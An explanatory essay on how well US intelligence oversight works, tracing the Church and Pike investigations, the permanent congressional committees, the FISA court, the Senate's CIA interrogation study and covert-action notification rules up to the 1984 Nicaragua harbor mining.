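# How well intelligence oversight bodies work, from the Church Committee to the FISA court

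## What the oversight bodies are and how to tell whether they work

An intelligence oversight body checks whether a spy agency obeys the law and its mandate. It is either outside the agency's chain of command or independent within it. The main US agencies are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers intelligence and runs secret operations abroad; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which handles domestic security as well as ordinary crime. Congress, the courts and the executive branch each have at least one oversight body, and almost all of these bodies date from 1975 or later.

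Intelligence agencies work in secret and hold most of the evidence about their own conduct, so their overseers know mainly what the agencies tell them. This problem is called information asymmetry. A food inspector can buy the product in a shop, and customers who fall ill will complain, but a person whose calls the NSA intercepts normally never finds out. The Church Committee, the Senate panel that investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976, had more access to their files than any outsider before it, but even it did not see everything. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA withheld from the committee records of $35,000 in hush money it had paid to help the killers of General René Schneider flee Chile. Schneider was the commander of the country's armed forces.

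### Before and after December 1974

The CIA was founded in 1947, and for its first quarter century Congress asked it for little information, so it had little to withhold. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes subcommittees of the two Armed Services committees as nominally responsible for the agency. Congress generally trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, calls 1947 to 1974 an "Era of Trust", in which reports to Congress were sketchy and often unwelcome. When the CIA's director tried in 1973 to brief Senator John Stennis, the senior overseer in the Senate, Stennis stopped him: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" The neglect was probably less uniform than such stories suggest. Snider, in *Intelligence in Recent Public Literature*, credits David Barrett's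 history of the period with showing that relations between the agency and Congress were much more complicated from the start.

On 22 December 1974 the *New York Times* published *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces* (Hersh, 1974), which alleged that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on opponents of the Vietnam War in the United States and had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. According to Haines's *Looking for a Rogue Elephant*, the charges stunned the White House and Congress, and President Gerald Ford appointed a commission to investigate them. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to open its own investigation (U.S. Senate Historical Office, *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*), and the House began another.

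### Five kinds of body

Today's oversight bodies differ in whether they approve acts in advance, as with a warrant, or review them afterwards, as with an audit or inquiry. They also differ in whether they can forbid an act or only advise against it.

An investigating committee is a temporary panel that Congress sets up to find out what has already gone wrong. It can demand documents and witnesses, but it cannot order an agency to stop anything. The Church Committee, for example, ended with 96 recommendations that could take effect only if others adopted them.

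The permanent committees are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and its House counterpart, created in 1977. The law requires the agencies to keep both "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities that are still being planned. The committees therefore hear of some acts in advance, but they cannot veto them. To stop an agency, they must persuade Congress to pass a law or withhold money.

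The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States, and it created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court. The court approves or rejects surveillance requests in advance, and its refusals bind the government. It sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Government lawyers therefore owe it a duty of candor, which requires them to disclose everything material, including what hurts their case. The court can also appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer who supplies arguments the government might not make.

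An inspector general is an official inside a department who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general mostly review actions after they have happened, and can recommend changes but not order them. The CIA had no independent inspector general until a 1989 law required one. Congress passed the law in response to the Iran-contra affair, in which White House staff had secretly used money from arms sales to Iran to finance a war in Nicaragua.

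The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programs, mostly ones already running. It can publish findings and give advice, but it cannot forbid anything. President Trump fired two of its members without cause, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the courts to defend the board against such removals.

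### The vocabulary of the law

Much of what these bodies examine is covert action or surveillance. A covert action is a secret operation to influence events abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Johnson's examples include propaganda, political money and paramilitary force. Since 1974 the CIA has needed a finding, the president's written authorization, before it can spend money on a covert action. For the most sensitive operations, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight instead of the full intelligence committees. The Gang of Eight consists of the party leaders in both chambers of Congress and the senior members of the two committees.

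Surveillance law depends on who the target is. A U.S. person is an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a company or association with corresponding ties to the United States. Under the original FISA procedure, the government must show the court, for each target, probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped that requirement for foreigners located abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead send the court a yearly certification that sets out the purposes of the surveillance and the procedures for choosing targets, handling the results and searching them. The court either approves the certification for up to a year or orders the government to fix it, but does not rule on the individual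 targets.

Foreigners write to Americans, so the collected data contain Americans' messages too. Minimization rules limit how agencies collect, keep and share information about U.S. persons. A query is a search of data already collected, and a U.S. person query uses a term that identifies an American, such as a name or an email address.

Section 702 also carried a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and the power lapsed on 12 June 2026. Surveillance has continued because the court reportedly approved a new certification in March and existing orders remain in force until they expire. In November, leading members of the intelligence committees were trying to restore the power before the newly elected Congress was seated. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the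 annual defense bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, named Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner as backers of a renewal before the new Congress.

### Principals, agents and alarms

Economists and political scientists describe the relation between an overseer and an agency with a general principal-agent model. A principal (a client, an employer, a legislature) engages an agent to do what the principal lacks the time or skill to do itself. *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson, 2017) applies the model to intelligence. The model assumes that the agent's goals differ from the principal's and that the agent knows more about its own actions. Together these conditions produce moral hazard, in which the agent takes risks that it would avoid if the principal were watching. The principal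 must arrange rewards, penalties and inspections so that the agent does what the principal would have done with the same information. Demanding reports may not give the principal that information, because a secret agency writes the reports itself.

There is an old dispute over whether legislators can control the expert officials they delegate to. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe one camp that equates delegation with abdication, since the experts can mislead legislators at will, and another that trusts oversight to prevent this. How well oversight of intelligence agencies works depends a good deal on where the overseer gets its information.

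*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find violations and to deter them by being seen to check. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, challenge them and seek a remedy, and lawmakers act when someone complains. Fire alarm oversight takes less effort from Congress because people with a stake in the agency's decisions do the monitoring. Congress may therefore still control an agency even when it seems inactive.

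The argument works well for farm subsidies but badly for wiretaps, because somebody has to see a problem before they can raise the alarm. In other fields, outside groups fill the gaps in Congress's knowledge, but intelligence is too secret for them to do so, and "Congress is on its own", according to Good Authority, a website written by political scientists. There are few such groups in any case. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, counted 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory and found that 1,101, about 4 percent, dealt with foreign policy of any kind.

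The only alarms left are insiders who talk and journalists who publish what they say. Hersh's article was one such alarm. Another was the 1986 report in a Middle Eastern newspaper that exposed the Iran-contra affair, after the White House staff responsible had denied the scheme in person to the leaders of both intelligence committees. Such alarms are rare and come late, so routine oversight has to rely on patrols, which require the agency to give overseers access. The FISA court doesn't fit either model neatly, because it examines every application it receives but the government decides what goes into each one.

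Congress has tended to add overseers after each scandal. Gibson argues that this makes matters worse, because each overseer can leave the work to the others and an agency can seek out the one most likely to agree. His evidence is that one scandal after another happened while several overseers were watching. This shows that having many overseers is not enough, but not that it does harm, since there is no comparable run of years in which a single strong overseer watched the same agencies. Defenders of overlapping committees reply that the overlap lets more members of Congress learn of programs that the public cannot see.

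### Four steps from an act to a correction

Oversight of a particular act depends on four steps, whichever body is responsible. Someone must record the act, the record or a fair account of it must reach the overseer, the overseer must understand what it means, and the agency must then change its conduct.

Oversight fails if any one of these steps fails. If a computer system does not log who searched for which name and why, no auditor can later judge the search. In the case of the Schneider payments, the second step failed because the records existed but the Church Committee did not get them. The same step failed on the overseer's side when Stennis declined to listen.

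Understanding is a less obvious weak point, because an agency can disclose a fact in full to people who cannot tell that it matters. Zegart found that only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked in an intelligence agency, while typically a third or more of armed services committee members had military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told her that learning the basics took up about half of a member's eight-year term on the committee, a limit the Senate abolished in 2005. The last step depends on the powers described above. The FISA court can withhold approval until the government fixes a procedure, but an inspector general or the PCLOB has to persuade someone else to act.

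Because the steps come in sequence, a moderate failure rate at each one leaves many improper acts uncorrected. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time and that the chances are independent. Then only about 41 percent of improper acts (0.8⁴) end in a correction. In practice the chances are not independent, because an official who wants to hide something is likely to both keep poor records and report them poorly. Deliberate abuse should therefore go uncorrected more often than honest error.

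### Why success is hard to measure

People disagree about which results an oversight body should be judged by. Zegart interviewed more than eighty officials, legislators and staff members, who named four purposes: keeping the agencies within the law, setting their priorities and budgets, improving their programs, and explaining their work to the public. A committee can be good at funding satellites but bad at stopping illegal wiretaps. Legality is the easiest purpose to test, because a statute or court order sets a standard that does not depend on the observer's politics.

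Even then, the best results of oversight are invisible. Intelligence officials told Zegart about "the threat of the green felt table", the prospect of having to defend an operation at a congressional hearing. An official who drops a plan because of that threat leaves no violation to find and often no document. Zegart concedes that this kind of oversight, which may be powerful, looks from the outside like no oversight at all.

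Researchers have measured oversight by counting what committees do. Zegart tallied the hearings of fifteen congressional committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005, and the intelligence committees came last in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Over the same two decades the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, while the Senate Commerce Committee considered 241. These figures are decent evidence of low effort but much weaker evidence of effect, because they omit the staff calls and visits that make up much of the daily work, and because one hearing that stops an illegal program is worth more than fifty that do not. Nearly everyone Zegart interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse, though both the overseers and the people they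 oversaw had grievances to air.

Counting violations raises a different problem, because an overseer may find only some of them and usually can't tell what share. An audit that finds 100 improper searches may have caught a tenth of 1,000 or four-fifths of 125, so the same count could come from a weak audit of an agency that behaves badly or a strong audit of one that behaves much better. If the count doubles the next year, either the conduct or the auditing may have changed. Auditing a random sample from a complete log of searches reduces this problem by providing a rate of violations, but the result still depends on the log and on the auditor's ability to recognize an improper search.

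The public record is also a skewed sample, made up largely of failures revealed by a leak, an inquiry or a declassified court opinion. Most quiet corrections stay secret, which makes oversight look worse than it is. Undiscovered abuses are also missing, which makes it look better, and no one can know which omission is larger. Stronger evidence comes from cases where documents released years later show what an agency knew on a given date and what it told its overseer that day. Those cases show which of the four steps failed and whether the overseer could have known.

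## Investigations that read the agencies' own files

Two Senate investigations have obtained intelligence agencies' own files on a large scale. The Church Committee collected files from several agencies in 1975 and 1976. Between 2009 and 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee obtained files on a single CIA program, the secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. A House investigation in 1975 sought similar access with less success.

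### How the Church Committee worked

The Senate's resolution of January 1975 listed fifteen subjects for the committee to investigate, from CIA spying inside the United States to whether the NSA needed a law to govern it. Six Democrats and five Republicans sat on the committee, with Frank Church of Idaho as chairman and John Tower of Texas, a Republican, as his deputy. The committee chose to study a few programs in depth, and it went back to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency to keep partisan bias out of the findings.

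According to the Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the first volume of its final report, a staff of 100 supported the eleven senators. The inquiry took fifteen months and involved more than 800 interviews, over 250 closed hearings and more than 110,000 pages of documents. The committee held most hearings in private to protect intelligence sources and televised a few to present selected cases.

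Senators Church and Tower obtained a promise of cooperation from President Ford, and their committee could issue subpoenas. But the Church Committee reported that it had never been able to examine an agency's files on its own, and that everything came "through the filter of the agency itself". The agencies refused to show the committee their agreements with informers and foreign intelligence services, and a court order prevented it from seeing President Nixon's files. The committee also cut three chapters from the published volume at the agencies' request.

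In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls being one of two staff members assigned to the Church Committee's investigation of the NSA, an agency about which almost nothing was public. The Congressional Research Service sent them one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The two Senate committees that funded the NSA had budget figures but nothing on its conduct. Retired employees complained about parking spaces, and briefings arranged by the NSA's director taught the investigators a good deal about the agency's mission but gave them no leads.

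The committee's breakthrough on the NSA came from a CIA document. In 1973 the CIA's director had ordered employees to report any past wrongdoing they knew of. The committee received the resulting compilation, known as the "family jewels", in May 1975 and found two references to the NSA in it. One concerned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams, and the other concerned a CIA request that the NSA monitor opponents of the Vietnam War.

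Snider asked the NSA about the office and got no answer for weeks. He sent written questions in July, and the NSA offered to brief only Church and Tower, who could not find a time to meet. On 8 August the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was eavesdropping on Americans' international communications, probably after a leak from the committee's own staff. The NSA then wanted to explain itself and briefed Snider later that month. In September the agency's retired deputy director told him most of the story.

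Under a program called SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams, which a courier carried from New York to NSA headquarters every day. A briefer said that in practice nobody looked at Americans' messages, but a retired NSA deputy director conceded that the agency had sometimes used Americans' names to pick out their telegrams.

Some of the most revealing papers arrived when the inquiry was nearly over. In March 1976 the Defense Department told Snider that an NSA employee had just found a file on SHAMROCK, and in April it sent nine more documents. They showed that the companies had worried from the start about whether the program was legal, and that the secretary of defense had assured two of them in 1947 that they would not be prosecuted. Snider found the timing "highly suspicious" but had no time to investigate it. The committee's volumes differ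 on when SHAMROCK began. One repeats the 1947 date Church had given publicly in November 1975, while the chapter Snider revised after seeing the new file gives August 1945.

### What the files revealed

The table lists the main domestic programs. Most of its figures come from two parts of the Church Committee's final report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) and *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

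| Program | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| FBI mail opening | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters in eight cities |
| SHAMROCK (NSA and its Army predecessors) | 1945–1975 | Millions of telegrams; in later years analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month |
| CIA mail opening | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters and an index of almost 1.5 million names |
| COINTELPRO (FBI) | 1956–1971 | More than 2,000 approved actions |
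| NSA watch lists, named MINARET in 1969 | Early 1960s–1973 | About 1,200 Americans and American groups on the civil disturbance list from 1967 |
| CHAOS (CIA) | 1967–1973 | 300,000 people indexed and files on about 7,200 Americans |

The dates of the CIA's mail opening depend on which programs one counts. *US Intelligence, Domestic Surveillance, and the Time of Troubles* (Robarge, 2024) describes four mail programs in four cities between 1952 and 1973.

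Under COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", FBI agents went beyond surveillance and tried to break up political groups and "neutralize" individuals. They wrote anonymous letters to destroy marriages and get people fired. They told the leader of a violent Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. They also mailed Martin Luther King Jr. a tape recorded by microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. The Church Committee could document these acts because the agents had asked headquarters for permission in writing and reported back on the results.

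The NSA deliberately kept a thinner record of MINARET. The FBI, the Secret Service and other agencies gave the NSA names of Americans active in antiwar and civil rights groups, and the NSA used the names to select messages from its intercepted traffic. The program's 1969 charter required staff to leave the NSA's name and the usual serial numbers off the resulting reports. The NSA also kept this material for only five years, so by 1975 it had destroyed everything from before the autumn of 1969. The Church Committee's count of about 2,000 reports therefore covers only the later years. The committee found no evidence in those reports of significant foreign support for the protesters, which the agencies had said they were looking for.

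The files also exposed deception inside the executive branch. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and FBI signed a paper for President Nixon stating that opening mail was illegal and had stopped, although it was continuing. Nixon approved resuming it, then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA carried on. CIA officials knew they were breaking the law and worried mainly about the "flap potential" if anyone found out.

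Access to the files let others test whether the surveillance had been useful. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, estimated that 1.3 percent of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. In about 2 percent, the FBI learned in advance of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the figures left out investigations of groups. The auditors answered that they had also sampled those files, and that the FBI had generally not reported advance knowledge of planned violence in them. The FBI did have some successes. For example, informants' reports helped it stop a plan to dynamite two city blocks.

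The assassination plots showed the limits of what investigators can learn from documents. In an interim report of November 1975, the committee described plots or coups involving leaders in Cuba, the Congo, the Dominican Republic, South Vietnam and Chile, including at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965. It could not establish whether any president had ordered an assassination, because officials had spoken in hints and euphemisms so that a president could later deny knowledge. In such cases, officials had deliberately avoided the first of the four steps, recording the act.

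All the programs in the table except SHAMROCK had ended before the committee existed. The FBI closed COINTELPRO in 1971 under threat of exposure. MINARET ended in 1973, after a Justice Department lawyer came across it while checking for wiretaps in a criminal case. The attorney general then told the NSA that MINARET's legality was questionable. The secretary of defense stopped SHAMROCK in May 1975, just as the committee was beginning to uncover it, although the NSA's briefer said the program wasn't producing much. The committee therefore mainly affected the rules for later programs.

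### What became of the recommendations

Congress adopted two of the largest proposals, a permanent Senate intelligence committee and FISA's requirement of court orders for domestic national security wiretaps. Other changes came from the executive branch. In February 1976, two months before the final report, President Ford issued Executive Order 11905, which restricted the agencies and banned political assassination. According to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, he wanted to sidestep any attempt by Congress to regulate the agencies. Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines for FBI domestic investigations. President Carter issued a new intelligence order in 1978, which President Reagan revoked in 1981.

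The biggest failure was the proposal for charters, laws defining what each agency may and may not do. The Church Committee called writing these laws a primary task for its successors and pointed out that no statute authorized the NSA's intelligence work. A long bill introduced in 1978 to create the charters never passed. The ban on assassination also remained a presidential order, which a later president can change without a vote in Congress.

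Snider, who was the CIA's inspector general when he wrote his account, credits the investigation with making the NSA "especially scrupulous" about Americans' communications. His view deserves weight because he had watched the agency from inside the government for more than two decades. But about two years after his account, following the September 2001 attacks, the NSA began intercepting some Americans' international calls without warrants on the president's order. The new habits seem to have held in ordinary times but weakened once a president overrode them.

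### The Pike Committee

The first chairman of the House investigation, Lucien Nedzi, lost his colleagues' trust in June 1975, when the press revealed that the CIA had briefed him on the "family jewels" two years earlier. The House started again in July under Otis Pike of New York, with a deadline of 31 January 1976. In *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*, Haines (1999), then the CIA's historian, gives an insider's account of what followed, but he also gives Pike credit.

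Church had negotiated terms of access, but Pike refused to negotiate. He told the CIA that his committee would set its own security rules and could declassify documents on its own. Church had focused on illegal acts, while Pike asked what intelligence cost and how well it worked. His staff sometimes demanded papers by the next day, and once asked for them "today, if possible".

In September, Pike published part of a CIA summary from October 1973 that had wrongly dismissed signs of an Egyptian attack on Israel. The White House objected to four words, "and greater communications security", because they implied that the United States could monitor Egyptian military communications. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had already leaked much the same information to the writers of a book about him. On 12 September, Ford nevertheless cut off the committee's access to all classified documents. Two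 weeks later, Pike accepted a compromise that gave the president the final say on what could be published. History News Network's *The Pike Committee and White House clashed over CIA secrets* describes the episode as close to a constitutional showdown, since the White House also feared setting a precedent for Congress's right to information.

Pike later maintained that the compromise did not cover his final report. His staff gave the CIA about a day to review a 338-page draft, and the committee then voted along party lines to publish it almost unchanged. On 29 January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the president certified that it contained no harmful information. The *New York Times* had already printed long extracts, and on 16 February the *Village Voice* published the text. An ethics inquiry did not find out who leaked it.

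The Pike Committee found that spending on foreign intelligence was three or four times what Congress had been told, and it judged that the warnings before the 1973 war were plainly wrong. It also concluded that the CIA had been "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser, who had sometimes forced operations on it. This contradicted Church's public suggestion that the agency was a "rogue elephant". Haines concedes that the committee's recommendations on budgets, audits and covert action were solid, and that Congress overlooked them in the uproar over the leak.

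### Did cooperation achieve more?

Church got better results. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) notes that all 14 of his committee's reports had bipartisan support, although some Democrats complained that he conceded too much to Republicans. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee within weeks of his final report, while the House did not create one until July 1977.

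The Pike and Church investigations are hard to compare because they worked under different conditions. Pike had about six months and Church fifteen. Senate leaders had balanced their committee politically, while House leaders had given theirs a large liberal majority. Pike's subjects also drew him into the sitting administration's disputes, whereas many of the worst abuses Church examined dated from earlier administrations. In December 1975, a month before the House vote, gunmen murdered the CIA's station chief in Athens, which turned attention away from the agencies' abuses.

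Church was not always cooperative either. In the autumn of 1975 his committee voted, largely along party lines, to publish its findings on SHAMROCK and name the three companies, even though Ford had telephoned members and sent the attorney general to plead against it. When Snider wrote his account, he knew of no other case of a congressional committee publishing information over a president's objection that it was classified. The NSA had stalled the committee for months and agreed to a full briefing only after the story appeared in the press.

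Cooperating with the agencies probably did little to make them more forthcoming. It helped Church at the end, when he needed to publish reports and win the votes to act on them. Pike found out a good deal in half the time but then lost control of his report.

### The study of CIA interrogation

The second major review of agency files began after the *New York Times* reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The CIA's director offered the Senate Intelligence Committee the cables that described the same sessions. Staff members found from the cables that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had told the committee, and in March 2009 the members voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

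The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it set up and maintained. One part of the network held the committee's own drafts and notes, and the two sides agreed that the CIA would stay out of it. CIA contractors read each document before releasing it, which helped push the cost above $40 million. The committee received more than six million pages, over fifty times as many as the Church Committee had. The White House withheld about 9,400 more documents while it considered whether to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications from Congress. In 2010 more than 900 documents or pages already given to the staff disappeared from the system, and the CIA later apologized.

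The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its study in December 2012 by 9 votes to 6. The full text runs to more than 6,700 pages, but the public has seen only a summary of about 500 pages, released in December 2014 as *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*. The staff mainly compared what CIA officials had told their overseers with what the agency's own cables recorded at the time.

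The committee found from the CIA's own records that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The CIA had told Congress that it held fewer than 100 detainees, but its records showed at least 119. In 2002 it told Justice Department lawyers that Abu Zubaydah, its first important prisoner, was the third or fourth man in al-Qaeda. The lawyers relied on that description when they approved waterboarding and other coercive methods for him. The CIA later concluded that he had not been a member of al-Qaeda. The committee also examined the twenty successes that the CIA most often credited to these methods and judged each claim wrong in some fundamental respect.

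In its formal response of June 2013, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run the program, had managed it badly at first and had made some inaccurate statements. It denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It also maintained that detainees had given valuable intelligence after coercive interrogation, but said no one could know whether other methods would have produced the same information. On the hunt for Osama bin Laden, for example, the committee found that the best information about his courier came from a detainee before the CIA used coercive methods on him. The CIA replied that other detainees had supplied important information after such treatment.

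The committee's Republican minority objected that the staff had interviewed none of the CIA officers involved. The Republicans had left the study in 2009, after the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, which made officers unwilling to talk. The majority answered that it had transcripts of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general and others. The lack of new interviews makes intent harder to judge, because an officer might have explained why a false statement had seemed true at the time. It matters much less for judging whether the statements matched the cables. Some interviews would have been possible after the criminal inquiry closed in August 2012, a few months before the vote.

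### The CIA's search of the committee's files

Among the millions of pages, the committee's staff had found drafts of an internal CIA summary of the same documents, prepared for the agency's former director Leon Panetta. According to the committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, the drafts supported several findings that the CIA's official response disputed. The CIA said it had never meant to hand them over. It suspected a security breach, and in January 2014 its employees searched the committee's side of the network to learn how the staff had got the drafts. A CIA lawyer then reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

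Feinstein made the search public in a Senate speech in March, and the CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, reported that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly gained or arranged access to the committee's files. The three specialists had shown a "lack of candor" when his investigators questioned them. CIA security staff had also read some of the Senate staff's emails after Brennan had ordered a halt. Buckley found no factual basis for the criminal report against the Senate staff. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders.

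The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone on either side. In January 2015, an accountability board chosen by Brennan recommended that nobody be disciplined, saying the 2009 agreement about the network had been too vague. The CIA had been able to read its investigators' work because it ran the computers they used.

### Why the evidence comes late

A staff with years to do the work exposed the CIA's false count of its detainees by adding up the cases in the agency's cables. Hearings alone could not have done so, because a senator who heard in 2006 that the CIA held fewer than 100 people had no way to check the number.

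Investigations that read an agency's own files start late and move slowly. SHAMROCK ran for thirty years before Congress learned of it. The CIA's interrogation program began in 2002, and President Obama ended it before the Senate committee voted to study it. Neither investigation could begin until someone outside the agency knew what to look for, and each time the first clue came from a newspaper. After that the agency controlled the pace, because its own people found the documents, checked them and decided what to hand over. The Senate committee then spent eight months in 2014 arguing with the CIA and the White House over what to black out of the summary.

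Investigating a program is also easier once the officials responsible for it have left office. The findings are then more complete but less useful to the people the program harmed, and they can later become inaccessible. In 2015 the Senate committee's new chairman, Richard Burr, who had opposed the study, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full text. A federal appeals court ruled the next year that the text belongs to Congress and that the public has no right to it under the Freedom of Information Act.

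## The permanent committees of Congress and notice of covert action

Congress created its two permanent intelligence committees to learn about secret programs in time to influence them, rather than years later, as the Church Committee had.

### How the committees work

The Senate created its committee on 19 May 1976 by a vote of 72 to 22. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill* describes in detail the committee's rules, which were meant to limit party politics. Party leaders choose the fifteen members, and the majority gets eight seats however large its lead in the Senate. Two members must come from each of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. The vice chairman comes from the minority and presides when the chairman is away. Members of both parties have the same access to the committee's information, and a single staff serves them all.

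The House committee, approved in July 1977 by 227 votes to 171, is more partisan than the Senate committee. Its seats follow the balance of the parties in the House, which at first gave the Democrats nine of thirteen. It has no vice chairman, each party hires its own staff, and its original rules did not guarantee the minority equal access to information.

Before 1976 the agencies briefed a few members and took their papers back afterward, because Congress had nowhere to store them. The new committees built secure offices and hired staff who needed security clearances. The CIA's director could comment on the Senate committee's prospective staff but could not choose them. Within two years the Senate committee had 50 staff members and the House committee had 20.

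The committees do most of their work behind closed doors. Their tools include hearings, briefings, letters, investigations and legally required agency reports, according to CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute. The Senate committee usually meets twice a week for about two hours, according to The Lugar Center, a policy institute that tracks congressional hearings.

Both committees write an annual bill authorizing intelligence spending. A 1986 law bars the agencies from spending money on any activity Congress has refused to fund. But the CIA's budget is hidden inside the defense budget, so the armed services committees must agree to the amount, and the appropriations committees can provide less. Supplemental spending bills, which the CIA has often used to pay for operations abroad, do not need the intelligence committees' authorization. Zegart considers this weak control over the budget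 one of the two main defects of congressional oversight, along with members' lack of expertise.

The duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" began as a nonbinding phrase in the Senate's 1976 resolution. President Carter imposed it on the agencies by executive order in 1978, and the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 made it law. The act also required agencies to give either committee any document it asked for, but set no criminal penalty for failing to do so.

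An agency still has to decide what is important enough to report. In 1991 the CIA heard that one of its sources in the Guatemalan military might have been involved in the death of an American. It did not tell the committees, and the Senate committee discovered this in 1995. Investigators found no evidence that the source had been involved, but the CIA disciplined twelve employees and forced two of them to retire. In 1996 it began requiring its operational units to review their work regularly for matters the committees should know about, and the number of written notices rose sharply.

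The notices also protected the CIA. John Moseman, a former head of its congressional affairs office, told Snider that after a failure the committees could no longer claim that nobody had told them, and that it was "up to them" to object. A notice therefore passes some of the responsibility to members of Congress, even if they lack the time or staff to look into the matter.

### From Hughes-Ryan to the Gang of Eight

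Until 1974 no law required the president to tell Congress about covert action. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, first through propaganda and political pressure and then by arranging a military coup. Snider found no CIA records showing that the agency had told its congressional overseers about either effort. In April 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, described the political campaign to a House subcommittee but told only its chairman about the coup plan. Representative Michael Harrington read the transcript and told the press what Colby had said.

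The outcry led to the Hughes-Ryan amendment of December 1974. It required the president to find personally that each CIA covert action was important to national security and to give "timely" notice of it to the "appropriate committees". Six committees qualified at first, and eight did once Congress had created the permanent intelligence committees.

Notifying more committees did not bring much more oversight. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled that the briefings were oral and often cursory, and that the two senior members and one or two aides who heard them could not tell anyone else. But the CIA's deputy director, Frank Carlucci, complained in 1978 that the amendment had left the agency's ability to carry out covert action "moribund", because even minor operations needed a finding. The intelligence committees agreed to accept general findings for routine,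 low-risk work such as anti-communist propaganda, while riskier operations would still need their own.

The next change followed two secret operations in Iran. In January 1980 CIA officers posing as a film crew brought six American embassy employees out of Tehran. In April the agency supported a failed military attempt to rescue the American hostages. President Carter told no committee about either operation until it was over. Most members accepted his reasons, but Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

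The 1980 act adopted his idea. It normally required advance notice to only the two intelligence committees. When the president judged it essential to limit notice further because of "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he could tell only the Gang of Eight. If he gave no advance notice at all, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the law's sponsors expected the eight leaders to decide when their colleagues should hear about an operation. The committees were supposed to write procedures for this, but their rules do not appear to contain any.

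### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

In December 1981 President Reagan signed a finding that authorized paramilitary training for the contras, rebels who opposed Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. A year later Congress banned support for the contras "for the purpose of overthrowing" that government. The ban was known as the Boland amendment, after the House committee's chairman, Edward Boland. For fiscal year 1984, Congress also capped spending on the contras at $24 million.

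Early in 1984, the administration, unsure whether Congress would provide more money, told the CIA to intensify its campaign. The new operations included mining Nicaraguan harbors. The 1980 act required the CIA to keep both committees fully and currently informed, including about significant activities it was planning.

On 6 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was responsible for the mining, as the Senate was considering a request for more money. The report surprised Barry Goldwater, the Senate committee's Republican chairman and a longtime defender of the agencies. He wrote to the CIA's director, William Casey, that he was "pissed off" and that this was "no way to run a railroad". On 10 April the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12.

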